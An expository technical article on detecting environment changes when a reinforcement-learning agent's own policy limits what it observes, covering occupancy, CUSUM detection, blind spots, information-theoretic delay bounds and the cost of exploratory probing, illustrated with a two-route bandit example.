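# Detecting changes in an environment when the agent's own policy decides what is observed

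## How does an agent's policy decide which changes can be seen?

Change detection uses statistics to notice, from a stream of data, that the process producing the data has changed. Factories use it to catch machines that have drifted out of adjustment. A sensor on such a machine takes its readings no matter what the person watching the screen does. But an agent that acts in the world, such as a delivery robot or a program that decides how much stock a shop orders, collects data about the actions it takes and the places it goes, and usually none about other actions and places. If something changes where it has no data, its logs look the same as before.

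### States, actions and occupancy

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can learn to act from rewards. At each step the agent is in a *state*, which is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. For a traffic-signal controller, that could be the length of the queue in each lane. The agent takes an *action*, such as giving certain lanes a green light, and receives a *reward*, a number that scores the result. It also makes a *transition* to a new state, usually with some randomness. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state.

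The standard formal model of this setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (Padakandla, Prabuchandran and Bhatnagar, 2019) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $R(s,a)$. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities and rewards depend only on the present state and action. $P$ and $R$ together are the environment. A *change point* is a time at which either of them changes, and an environment that stays constant between change points is *piecewise stationary*.

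The *occupancy* of a policy is the share of time it spends in a given state, or taking a given action there. Theorists often use a version in which early steps count for more. Write $p_t$ for the probability that an agent with policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$. The definition in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) then comes to

$$d^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\bigl(p_0 + \gamma p_1 + \gamma^2 p_2 + \dots\bigr),$$

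where $\gamma$, a number below 1, is the discount per step. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the values add up to 1 over all state-action pairs. Occupancy matters here because, as *AutoQD* (2025) notes, a policy's expected return (its total discounted reward) is an expectation under its occupancy. Up to a constant factor it is the sum of $d^{\pi}(s,a)\,R(s,a)$ over all pairs. A pair with occupancy zero enters that sum with weight zero, so its reward can rise or fall by any amount and the agent's score stays where it was.

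The simplest case is the *bandit*, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes as having a single, constant state. Each action, or "arm", has its own distribution of rewards, and nothing carries over from one choice to the next.

A two-armed bandit illustrates most of what follows. An agent makes trips by route A or route B. A trip succeeds with probability 0.7 by A and 0.5 by B, and a success is worth 1 and a failure 0. The agent has learned these rates and always takes A, which is the right policy, so the occupancy of A is 1 and that of B is 0.

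### Kinds of change

*Distribution shift* means that data come from a different distribution than the one on which a system was trained or tested. In supervised learning, where a model predicts an output $Y$ from an input $X$, the usual classification depends on which factor of $P(X,Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X)$ changes. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) defines *covariate shift* as a change in the input distribution $P(X)$ alone and *concept drift* as a change in the relation $P(Y \mid X)$ alone.

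For an agent, the input is the state and action, and the output is the reward and next state. More rainy days would change the inputs. If trips by the same route in the same weather start to fail more often, the change is in how actions lead to outcomes. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (Taschin, Lazraq and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction for traffic signals. A new pattern of vehicles across the lanes is covariate shift. If the same queues now develop differently over the next few minutes, $P(s' \mid s,a)$ has changed, and the controller's learned estimates of each action's value are out of date. *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (Lee and Shim, 2025) uses "model drift" for changes in transitions or rewards, to distinguish them from drift in supervised learning.

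The supervised classification assumes that inputs come from outside, but an agent's inputs include its own actions. If it switches from A to B, its logs will contain a large covariate shift even if the environment hasn't changed. $P(Y \mid X)$ can also change at an $X$ that the policy never produces, and that change won't appear in the logs. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) sorts changing environments by what changes, how the change unfolds and how observable it is to the agent, and the policy affects the last of these.

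### What a detector does

A change detector compares recent data with a reference, which may be a store of older data or a probability model. Lee and Shim use older data. They treat each run of the agent as a string of visited states and count the edits that turn a recent string into an earlier one. CUSUM (cumulative sum), the classic procedure in the survey by Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, uses a probability model. It needs two distributions, one for normal operation and one for the change the analyst wants to detect. For each observation, it adds the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities (change over normal) to a running score, and resets the score to zero whenever the score would go negative. It raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

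If the agent is testing for a drop in route A's success rate from 0.7 to 0.4, each success adds $\ln(0.4/0.7) = -0.56$ to the score and each failure adds $\ln(0.6/0.3) = 0.69$. While the rate is still 0.7, the average step is $-0.18$, so the score stays near zero. After the drop, the average step is $+0.19$ and the score climbs. This 0.19 is the *KL divergence* between the two distributions, which is the average evidence each observation provides for distinguishing them.

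A higher threshold lowers the *false alarm rate*, which is how often the monitor reports a change when none has happened, but lengthens the *detection delay*, which is the time between a change and the alarm. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with noisy data whose mean moves from 0 to 0.1 at observation 500, a step too small to see by eye. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM raised the alarm 60 observations after the change. A threshold of 1 would have detected the change sooner, but it produced a false alarm at observation 112. When the permitted false alarm rate $\alpha$ is small, the shortest achievable delay is about $|\ln \alpha|$ divided by the KL divergence, and CUSUM achieves this delay. If the operator of route A accepts one false alarm in 10,000 trips, the drop to 0.4 takes about 9.2/0.19, or 48 trips, to detect.

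In the classical theory, the environment alone determines the KL divergence, but for an agent it also depends on the action. *Quickest Change Detection with Controlled Sensing* (2023) studies observations whose distribution depends on the controller's actions, and concludes that the control policy and the detector should be designed together. In the example of the two routes, if B went from 0.5 to 0.9, each trip by B would provide 0.37 units of evidence, so an alarm would come after about 25 such trips at the same false alarm rate. Trips by A would provide no evidence of the change.

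### Four changes on two routes

Suppose a new bridge raises B's success rate to 0.9. The agent keeps taking A and succeeding seven times in ten, so its records show no change beyond the usual noise. But it now loses an average of 0.2 successes per trip by not taking B, or 200 over a thousand trips. This loss, compared with always taking the best action available at the time, is called *regret*. One can prove that no analysis of trips by A, however many there are, would reveal it.

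Padakandla and colleagues describe the same problem in a full MDP. The environment changes so that a different policy becomes optimal, but transitions and rewards stay the same for every action the old optimal policy takes. An agent that follows the old policy sees no change in the distribution of its data, so they have the agent occasionally take a random action.

A store's order size can hide unmet demand without anyone noticing. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a store that keeps its old order size and sells out. The retailer learns that everything it stocked was sold, but not whether a larger order would have sold too. Refitting the demand model on fresh sales may not help, because a model that estimates each state and action separately keeps its original value for an action nobody tries.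 The paper calls this property *lock-in*. It also shows that when the value of an untried action rises steadily, regret grows with the square of time. If B's success rate rose by 0.001 per trip after equalling A's, an agent that kept choosing A would have lost about 5 successes after 100 trips and about 20 after 200.

If roadworks instead cut A's success rate from 0.7 to 0.4 and leave B's at 0.5, the agent's own success rate falls because it takes A every day. A detector then detects the drop in about 48 trips.

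B might instead fall from 0.5 to 0.2. The logs don't change, and the agent loses nothing yet because it would not have taken B anyway. The change does harm when A closes and the agent falls back on B, which it still rates at 0.5. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, call such changes *dormant*, meaning that under the current policy the data have exactly the same distribution with the change as without it. Their cases are mechanical, such as a robot joint that weakens while the current task doesn't use it, though a later task will. Their agent gets a small budget of test movements before it learns its next task. For each candidate task, it must then have ready either a policy with a lower bound on its return or a decision to use a designated safe fallback. In the two-route example, the fallback is B itself, so the agent would discover the change only when it needed B.

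In the last variant, the two routes share a cause of change. Heavy snow cuts A to 0.4 and B to 0.2. The change at B is visible through A, in the sense that A's record falls and sets off an alarm. Whether the agent can also learn about B from this fall depends on what it knows about the link between the two routes. Parikh and colleagues model all drift as passing through one unrecorded variable, such as demand, and set a stricter standard for visibility. A drift that makes an untried action best is visible only if the data from the current policy determine the new best action. A's fall to 0.4 does not meet this standard by itself, because roadworks on A would have produced the same fall. An agent that knew snow was the cause, and that snow takes 0.3 off every route, could correct its figure for B without going there.

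B is a *blind spot* of the always-A policy. A blind spot is a state or action that a policy never visits, or visits too rarely for a change there to be detectable in useful time. An agent that took B on one trip in a hundred would need about 2,500 trips to collect the 25 observations that reveal the bridge.

### Three questions for a monitor

People who install a monitor may want to know whether the environment has changed, whether the agent's performance has dropped, or whether another policy would now do better. The answers to these questions can differ, as they do for the two routes.

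| What happened | Success rate in A's record | Has the environment changed? | Has performance dropped? | Would always taking B do better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7 | No | No | No |
| B rises to 0.9 | 0.7 | Yes | No | Yes |
| B falls to 0.2 | 0.7 | Yes | No | No |
| A falls to 0.4 | 0.4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A falls to 0.4 and B to 0.2 | 0.4 | Yes | Yes | No |

The top three rows produce the same record but differ on whether the environment has changed and whether B is better. The bottom two also share a record but differ on whether B is better. Data from A can therefore answer only the question about performance, because it is the only one of the three whose answer is the same whenever the record is the same. A falling record proves that something changed, but a flat one can't rule out a change.

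Some changes that show up in the data may not require action. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) measured how data shifts affected the accuracy of TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data. Accuracy fell by 83.5 percentage points on one dataset and by 1.5 on another, and rose by 9.5 on a third, which covers adult incomes. The paper counts an alarm on either of the last two as false. The practitioners in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) detect shifts easily but have trouble telling technical failures from harmless changes, so they ask analysts who know the business. *WATCH* (2025) automates part of the diagnosis by running two detectors, one of which looks only at inputs. If both raise an alarm, the likely cause is an extreme shift in the inputs; if only the other detector does, the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. On the two routes, this method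 would help explain a fall at A but would have no data to work with at B.

Other monitors track performance directly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that raises an alarm only when a model's average loss since deployment is demonstrably above its original level plus a tolerance. The method bounds the probability of ever raising a false alarm, with no assumption about how the data shift. Averaging over the whole period since deployment can delay detection. Suppose the tolerance is 0.05 and the failure rate jumps to 0.6 after a thousand trips by A at a rate of 0.3. The average would pass the 0.35 threshold only after 200 more trips, and no alarm is due before then. Such a monitor would never raise an alarm about the bridge at B, and correctly so, because the agent still performs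 as well as before, even though it could now do better.

The hardest of the three questions is whether another policy would do better. *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits* (Suk and Kpotufe, 2021) addresses a version of it. Among all changes in a bandit, the paper distinguishes those that alter which arm is best, and among these the *significant* shifts, after which no arm is still safe to play. An arm stops being safe once its regret over some stretch of $n$ rounds reaches $\sqrt{Kn}$, where $K$ is the number of arms. With two routes and a gap of 0.2, that takes 50 trips. B had already stopped being safe while it was worse than A, so the bridge would count as a significant shift once A also stopped being safe, about 50 trips after the bridge opened. If the bridge closed sooner, it would not count. This is a sensible standard for when an agent should start exploring again, but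 to apply it, the algorithm must estimate the gap between arms, which requires occasionally replaying arms it has discarded.

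## Why can no monitor detect a change where the agent never goes?

No detector can find the bridge on route B from trips on route A, because the records of those trips have the same distribution whether or not the bridge is there. The proof has five steps.

### Two environments, one log

Compare two environments that start the same way and have the same transitions and rewards everywhere except in a set $Z$ of state-action pairs. On the two routes, $Z$ contains only trips by B. The agent's policy $\pi$ has zero occupancy in $Z$. Its log lists every state, action and reward, and a particular log has probability

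$$\mu(s_1)\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\; p(r_t, s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of the starting state, $h_t$ is everything in the log before action $a_t$, and $p$ gives the probability of the reward and next state.

1. The factors $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ are the same in both environments, because the agent chooses from its log and has no other way to tell which environment it is in.
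2. The factors $p$ are the same for every pair outside $Z$.
3. In the first environment, the agent has no chance of entering $Z$. The steps that lead up to a first entry all lie outside $Z$ and have the same probabilities in the second environment, so the agent has no chance of entering $Z$ there either.
4. Every possible log therefore has the same probability in both environments.
5. A monitor is a rule that turns a log into an alarm or no alarm, perhaps with the help of some random numbers. It raises an alarm equally often in both.

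A monitor that raises a false alarm in 1% of runs will therefore also raise an alarm in 1% of the runs in which the bridge opens. A longer log doesn't change this, and neither does reweighting the data, since there are no trips by B to reweight. The argument also covers agents that learn, because $\pi$ may depend on the whole history. For example, it applies to the detector of Padakandla and colleagues, which uses the states and rewards that the agent collects while learning.

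The argument doesn't cover information from outside the log, such as a news report about the bridge. It also doesn't rule out scheduling an alarm based on a rough idea of how often bridges open. Lo and Bloch (2026), in *Covert Bayesian Quickest Change Detection*, study an observer who can learn whether a channel has changed only by probing it. If the change arrives with probability $\rho$ at each step, an observer who never probes can wait $|\ln\alpha|/d$ steps, where $d = |\ln(1-\rho)|$, and then raise an alarm that is false with probability at most $\alpha$. If the bridge has a 1 in 1,000 chance of opening on each trip and $\alpha = 0.01$, the alarm comes on trip 4,603, whether the bridge opened on the first trip or not at all.

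### The evidence from rare visits

Suppose the agent now takes B occasionally. Write $D(s,a)$ for the KL divergence between what the agent observes after action $a$ in state $s$ in the changed environment and what it would observe in the old one. *Adaptive Sampling for Best Policy Identification in Markov Decision Processes* (2020) defines this quantity as the divergence between the reward distributions plus the divergence between the next-state distributions, so it covers both kinds of change. The total evidence in a log is then

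$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{log}) = \sum_{s,a} \mathbb{E}[N(s,a)]\; D(s,a),$$

where $\mathbb{E}[N(s,a)]$ is the expected number of visits to the pair after the change, calculated for the changed environment. Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, prove this for changes in transitions. To see why it holds, divide the probability of a log in the changed environment by its probability in the old one, and take the logarithm. The policy's factors cancel because the agent follows the same rule in both. What remains is a sum with one term per step, and the average term at a given pair is $D(s,a)$.

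The proof requires that every observation possible in the new environment was also possible in the old one. Otherwise the divergence is infinite, and a single observation that was impossible in the old environment proves that it changed. The log must also end after a finite time, which can be the time of the alarm.

Once an agent's behaviour settles into a steady pattern, its expected visits to each state grow in proportion to occupancy, the share of time it spends there. *Policy evaluation from a single path* (2022) gives the corresponding formula for a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one. The evidence in $n$ steps is $n$ times the average divergence across states, weighted by occupancy, plus a term for the starting state.

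No test can extract more evidence than the log contains. If a monitor raises an alarm with probability $p$ when there is a change and $q$ when there isn't, the KL divergence between two coin flips with these probabilities can't exceed the total for the log. This limits detection even when the number of trips is small. Each trip by B after the bridge opens provides 0.368 nats of evidence (the unit when logarithms are natural). If the agent makes 100 trips and takes B 1% of the time, it takes B once on average. A monitor with a 1% chance of a false alarm over those 100 trips then has at most an 18% chance of detecting the bridge. A 50% chance of detection requires at least 1.61 nats, which takes an average of 4.4 trips by B, or about 440 trips in total.

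### Detection delay

The delay follows from the CUSUM score, which changes only on trips by B. If the agent takes B on a share $\varepsilon$ of its trips, the score climbs by an average of $\varepsilon D$ per trip, where $D$ is the divergence at B, and reaches a threshold of $\ln(1/\alpha)$ after about

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{\varepsilon\, D}\ \text{trips.}$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$, which here allows about one false alarm per hundred visits to B, the threshold is 4.6 and the agent needs about 12.5 visits. The table shows how many trips this takes and how many successes the agent misses in the meantime by still taking A.

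| Share of trips by B | Trips until the alarm | Successes missed by then |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 23 |
| 1% | 1,250 | 248 |
| 0.1% | 12,500 | 2,500 |
| 0 | never | no limit |

This first-order estimate becomes accurate as $\alpha$ gets small, but it is rough at $\alpha = 0.01$. Each success at B adds 0.59 to the score and each failure subtracts 1.61, so the earliest possible alarm from a score of zero comes after eight successes in a row. With the bridge open, that happens 43% of the time.

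Simulations in *Bandit Quickest Changepoint Detection* (Gopalan, Lakshminarayanan and Saligrama, 2021) closely match the dependence on the visit rate. One location in a row of locations changes, and a sensor can check only one location at a time. A sensor directed to the changed location took about 30 steps to detect the change. A sensor that checked locations at random took 306 steps with 10 locations and 764 with 25, about 10 and 25 times as long.

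The same paper proves a lower bound that holds for every detector, including one that picks its next action in light of what it has seen. Let $\tau$ be the time of the alarm, and suppose that without a change the detector has a probability of at most $\alpha \le 1/10$ of raising an alarm before step $m$. If a change occurs at the first step, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\tau] \;\ge\; \min\left\{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{20\,\max_a D(a)},\ \frac{m}{2}\right\}.$$

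The proof splits detectors into two groups. Those in the first group have at least a one-half probability of raising no alarm before step $m$ after a change, so their average delay is at least $m/2$. Any other detector raises an alarm before step $m$ with probability at least one half when there is a change, and at most $\alpha$ when there isn't. For the alarm probabilities to differ this much, the log must contain at least $\ln(1/\alpha)/20$ nats of information. By the identity above, this information equals the sum over actions of expected visits times $D(a)$, which is at most $\mathbb{E}[\tau]$ times the largest $D(a)$. Dividing by the largest $D(a)$ gives the bound.

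The last step of the proof assumes nothing about which actions the agent takes, so it counts every trip as giving as much evidence as the most informative action. If only B has changed, the sum has a single term and this step is unnecessary. The expected number of visits to B must then be at least $\ln(1/\alpha)/(20D)$, and an agent that takes B at rate $\varepsilon$ needs $1/\varepsilon$ times as many trips. If the agent never takes B, the log contains no evidence of the change, so every detector is in the slow group however large $m$ is.

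The model behind the bound is simpler than a full MDP because each observation depends only on the chosen action and on whether the change has happened. The constant is also loose. For the bridge, with B on 1% of trips, the bound guarantees a delay of at least 63 trips, while the first-order estimate is 1,250. *Quickest Change Detection with Controlled Sensing* criticises the work because the delay that Gopalan and colleagues guarantee for their own algorithm is more than 160 times their lower bound. It also objects that limiting false alarms only before step $m$ lets a detector raise an alarm automatically at step $m+1$, with no delay for a change at that moment. An appendix by Gopalan and colleagues extends the bound to later changes by limiting false alarms in the $m$ steps after the change point. The critics prove a sharper result. If the mean time to a false alarm is at least $\Gamma$,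 the worst-case delay is at least about $\ln\Gamma / \max_a D(a)$ for large $\Gamma$, and their procedure achieves this.

The algorithms in both papers need at least one action with a positive divergence. Gopalan and colleagues note that without one, some changes could be "completely undetectable". An agent with a job to do must also take such an action. Algorithms that choose where to probe, such as *FAST* (2026), can come within a constant factor of the shortest possible detection delay, but the policy that earns the most reward may be a poor one for detection.

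*Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes* (Banerjee, Liu and How, 2016) quantifies this for a warehouse that holds up to 20 units and faces a sudden change in demand. Under the cheapest ordering policy for the old demand, each step provided 2.56 nats of evidence of the change. The most informative policy provided 8.45, so it would have detected the change in less than a third of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change* (2023) notes that the policy that detects a change fastest, which it calls the "best QCD policy" (for quickest change detection), can also depend on the detection algorithm.

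### What the change costs the current policy

If an agent can't detect a change because it never visits the part of the environment that changed, the change also can't affect the reward the agent receives. This follows from the *simulation lemma*, a standard result in reinforcement learning. One version, in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), bounds the difference between a policy's expected returns in two environments by the distance between the distributions of logs in those environments. When the logs are identically distributed, that distance is zero, so the expected returns are equal.

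Another version shows how much each state contributes. *Model-Advantage and Value-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves an exact equality, which in the notation used here comes to

$$V' - V = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} d^{\pi}(s,a)\Bigl[\Delta R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}\Delta P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')\Bigr].$$

$V$ and $V'$ are the policy's expected returns before and after the change, and $V(s')$ is its expected return from state $s'$ in the old environment. $\Delta R$ and $\Delta P$ are the changes in rewards and transitions, and $d^{\pi}$ is the occupancy in the new environment. The term in brackets is the effect of taking one step in the new environment and all later steps in the old one. The discounted sum of these effects over time is the full difference between $V$ and $V'$.

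If only transitions change and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the difference is at most

$$\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sum_{s,a} d^{\pi}(s,a)\,\mathrm{TV}(s,a),$$

as *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) shows. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new transitions give to any event. Every term contains the occupancy, so an unvisited pair contributes nothing, however much it changes.

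The two routes have no later states to consider, so the average change per trip is occupancy times the change in the success rate. An agent that takes B 1% of the time gains $0.01 \times 0.4 = 0.004$ successes per trip from the bridge, which raises its overall success rate from 0.698 to 0.702. A monitor that tracks only this overall rate gets about a hundredth of the evidence it would get from B's results alone.

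Some versions of the lemma use the largest change anywhere in the environment instead of an average over the states the policy visits. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024), the bound rises to $1/(1-\gamma)$, the highest possible return, if rewards at some state may change completely. This bound holds for any policy, which is useful when the next policy is unknown. But it would be just as large for a change at an unvisited state as for the same change at a state the agent visits often.

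### When a blind spot does harm

The simulation lemma compares the same policy in two environments. It doesn't compare the policy with a better one, and it no longer applies once the agent's behaviour changes.

The most obvious loss comes from missing improvements such as the bridge, at 0.2 successes per trip. Detecting a change slowly can also do harm. In Banerjee and colleagues' warehouse, each unit of unmet demand cost 100. An agent that followed the old best policy until its detector raised an alarm had an average total cost of 4,980, compared with 4,057 for an agent that knew when the change happened.

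Harm can also come from a sensible policy update. Suppose B has fallen unnoticed from 0.5 to 0.2, and A later falls to 0.45. The detector catches the drop at A, and the agent switches to B, which it still rates at 0.5. Its success rate falls to 0.2. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the simulation lemma with a term for this risk. The error in predicting a new policy's return depends on how wrong the model is on the data and on how far the new policy departs from the one that collected them. In this example, the agent soon detects the error because each trip by B provides 0.19 nats of evidence against the old rating. About 24 trips are enough at $\alpha = 0.01$, during which the agent has about 6 fewer successes than if it had stayed on A.

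An agent that needs a fallback may not have time for 24 trips. People rely on a backup generator once the main supply has failed, so they first observe a fault in the generator when it does the most damage. Nguyen and Huynh therefore have their agent test for dormant changes before its next task.

Rare states can be dangerous even for a policy that never changes. The evidence from a visit depends on the probabilities of the outcomes, while the loss also depends on how bad those outcomes are. Suppose the agent takes a mountain road on one trip in 10,000, and a landslide raises the chance of an accident there from 1% to 10%. Each visit provides 0.144 nats of evidence, so an alarm at $\alpha = 0.01$ takes about 32 visits, or 320,000 trips. By then the agent will have had about three accidents. If an accident is as bad as 10,000 failed trips, the average loss from the landslide is equivalent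 to 0.09 successes per trip, nearly half the loss from ignoring the bridge.

### Detecting a distant change indirectly

An agent can sometimes detect a change in a place it never visits if the change also affects a place it does visit. The bridge at B might draw traffic away from A and raise A's success rate from 0.7 to 0.75. Each trip by A would then provide 0.0062 nats of evidence, more than the 0.0037 nats per trip that an agent gets by taking B 1% of the time. The identical-logs argument no longer applies, because the two environments now differ at A. But better traffic lights on A could raise its success rate by the same amount, so the agent could not tell from these trips alone whether B had changed.

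Knowing what forms a change can take also helps. Gopalan and colleagues consider changes that spread over a group of neighbouring locations. If the locations are arranged in a row and every change covers at least two adjacent ones, a sensor that checks the fourth and sixth can detect any change that includes the fifth. It would miss a change that affected only the fifth.

Lubenia and Banerjee (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Constrained Experiment Design*, use one source of data to decide when to consult another that takes more resources. In their example, a battery-powered system has a motion sensor and a video sensor that is more accurate but uses more power. The method assumes that a change shows up in the data from both. If the motion sensor carried no evidence of the change, the system would turn on the camera only because the algorithm limits how many motion readings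 it takes in a row.

Many learned models share parameters across states, so data from one place change predictions about another. The rule that snow lowers the figure for every route by the same amount links routes in this way, but trips by route A can't test whether the rule gives the right figure for route B. The log from A would be the same whether B was still under snow or a plough had cleared it.

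Gopalan and colleagues' general requirement for their sensors is that, for any two possible changes, some action must give different results. An agent that stays on A needs trips by A alone to meet this requirement, but they give the same results for snow with the plough and snow without it. Older records of both routes in snow could justify a link between the routes, but only if that link has stayed the same since the agent last took B.

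## How much must an agent explore to notice changes elsewhere?

An agent that still takes route B now and then will eventually notice a new bridge there. Each such trip is a *probe*, an action taken to check for changes rather than because it looks best. While B is the worse route, each probe loses 0.2 successes on average, so the agent has to weigh that loss against the successes it would lose by noticing a change late. Standard learning algorithms assume a fixed environment, where an agent does better if it stops probing almost entirely.

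### Why good learners stop looking

UCB (upper confidence bound) algorithms, a widely used family of bandit algorithms, score each action by the highest success rate that its record still makes plausible, then take the action with the highest score. A short record leaves a wide range of success rates plausible, so these algorithms sometimes retry an action that has looked bad, but they do so less and less often. Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs*, point out that UCB and its refinement klUCB try inferior actions only about $\ln T$ times in $T$ rounds, up to a constant factor.

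On the two routes, klUCB takes B about $\ln T / 0.087$ times in $T$ trips, where 0.087 is the KL divergence between success rates of 0.5 and 0.7. It therefore takes B 124 times in the first 50,000 trips and only eight times in the next 50,000. Those eight trips are unevenly spaced, and if a trip by B fails at around trip 50,000, the next one comes at around trip 83,000. After the bridge opens, successes at B would raise its score and bring the agent back sooner, but only once the agent has taken B again.

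*A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) examined a seller who can choose from a finite set of prices and values early profits more than late ones. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) recounts that such a seller may never learn what demand is like, even if the seller experiments optimally.

A version with two routes shows why. Suppose the agent values each trip at 99% of the one before. It knows that route A succeeds at a rate of 0.7, and it thinks route B is equally likely to have a rate of 0.9 or 0.5. It starts with B, which is as good as A on average and which it can learn about by trying. Each failure at B divides the odds in favour of 0.9 by five, so after three failures in a row the probability of 0.9 is down to 0.8%. Finding that B has a rate of 0.9 would be worth at most $0.2/(1-0.99) = 20$ extra successes, so the expected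 gain from another trip by B is at most 0.8% of 20, or 0.16. The expected loss is larger, at $0.992 \times 0.2 \approx 0.198$. The agent is therefore right to stop, and it never takes B again. But if B's rate really is 0.9, this happens in at least one run in a thousand, and the agent never discovers its mistake because trips by A give it no information about B.

Harrison and colleagues give an example in which a seller can keep collecting sales data without learning anything about demand. The chance of a sale at price $p$ is either $1.4 - 0.9p$ or $0.8 - 0.3p$, and the seller doesn't know which. Both formulas give 0.5 at a price of 1, so neither a sale nor a refusal at that price helps the seller tell them apart. A seller who always charges the price that currently looks best can drift to this price and stay there. Harrison and colleagues propose two variants of this policy that keep the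 total loss below a fixed limit however long the selling goes on.

In these examples the environment is fixed, and an agent has usually learned the truth by the time it stops exploring. If the environment can change, what the agent learned may later become false.

### A limit on low regret

Aurélien Garivier and Eric Moulines proved in 2011 that an algorithm can't have very low regret in an environment that never changes and also guarantee low regret in environments that do. *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2019) restates the result as follows. If an algorithm's regret over $T$ rounds is $R$ in some fixed environment, then there is another environment, with at most two change points, in which its regret is at least $cT/R$ for some constant $c$.

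The two routes show why. Suppose an agent loses an average of only 20 successes over 100,000 trips when nothing changes. Each trip by B loses 0.2 successes on average, so the agent takes B an average of 100 times. Divide the run into 200 blocks of 500 trips. The average block contains half a trip by B, so in at least one block the agent has at least a 50% chance of not taking B at all. Now let the bridge open at the start of that block and close at the end. Until the agent takes B, its log has the same distribution as it would without the change, so it still has at least a 50% chance of missing the whole episode. If it does, it loses 100 successes, so its average loss is at least 50.

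The same argument gives a loss of at least $0.01\,T/R$ for any $R$. An agent whose regret grows like $\ln T$ when nothing changes therefore risks a loss of order $T/\ln T$ when something does. To keep the larger of the two as small as possible, the agent has to let both grow like $\sqrt{T}$.

### The price of probing

How often should the agent probe? Suppose the bridge opens once per $L$ trips and the detector needs $n$ visits to B. If the agent takes B on a share $\varepsilon$ of its trips, the detection delay is $n/\varepsilon$, as in the previous section, and the cost per trip is about

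$$0.2\,\varepsilon + 0.2\,\frac{n}{\varepsilon L}.$$

The first term is the loss from probing and the second is the loss from the delay. The table uses $n = 12.5$ and $L = 50{,}000$.

| Share of trips by B | Successes lost to probes | Trips until the alarm | Successes lost to delay | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 12,500 | 2,500 | 2,510 |
| 1% | 100 | 1,250 | 250 | 350 |
| 1.6% | 158 | 790 | 158 | 316 |
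| 5% | 500 | 250 | 50 | 550 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 125 | 25 | 1,025 |

The agent loses the fewest successes, 316 in total, at $\varepsilon = \sqrt{n/L}$, or about 1.6%, where the two terms are equal. An agent that makes 50,000 trips after the change without probing loses 10,000.

With the best share, the total loss per change is $0.4\sqrt{nL}$. Over $T$ trips with $N$ evenly spaced changes, $L$ is $T/N$ and the losses add up to $0.4\sqrt{nNT}$. This is the square-root law of changing bandits. Making the run four times as long with the same number of changes doubles the loss and halves the best share of probes. If the agent watches $K$ alternatives instead of one, each needs its own probes, and the loss grows by a factor of $\sqrt{K}$.

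No algorithm can improve on the square root in general. In bandits with $A$ actions, Huang and colleagues prove that for every algorithm there is an environment with at most $N$ changes where its regret is at least $\frac{\sigma}{27}\sqrt{(A-1)(N+1)T}$, where $\sigma$ measures the noise in the rewards. The constant is small, so for two routes, one change and 50,000 trips, the bound is only about six lost successes. The environments in the proof all change at the same times, and Huang and colleagues note that an algorithm that knew those times could achieve the bound. The bound therefore includes the regret from relearning after each change but not the regret from taking time to notice it.

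The best share depends on $L$, which an operator rarely knows, but a rough guess is good enough. If $\varepsilon$ is too high or too low by a factor of two, the total loss rises by 25%, while an error by a factor of ten makes it five times as large. The detector needs 12.5 visits if the operator accepts about one false alarm per hundred visits to B. If the operator accepts only one in 10,000, the detector needs 25 visits and the smallest possible loss rises from 316 to 447.

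### Detecting a change and starting again

Some algorithms for changing bandits need no detector. They give old rewards less weight or use only rewards from a recent window. As B's past rewards lose weight or leave the window, its score rises and the agent tries it again, so the agent keeps rechecking B without an explicit schedule. The best window length depends on the number of changes. Even with a well-chosen window, the known regret bounds that hold for any gap between actions grow like $T^{2/3}$, which is faster than $\sqrt{T}$. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) proves a lower bound for sliding-window UCB that holds for any window length.

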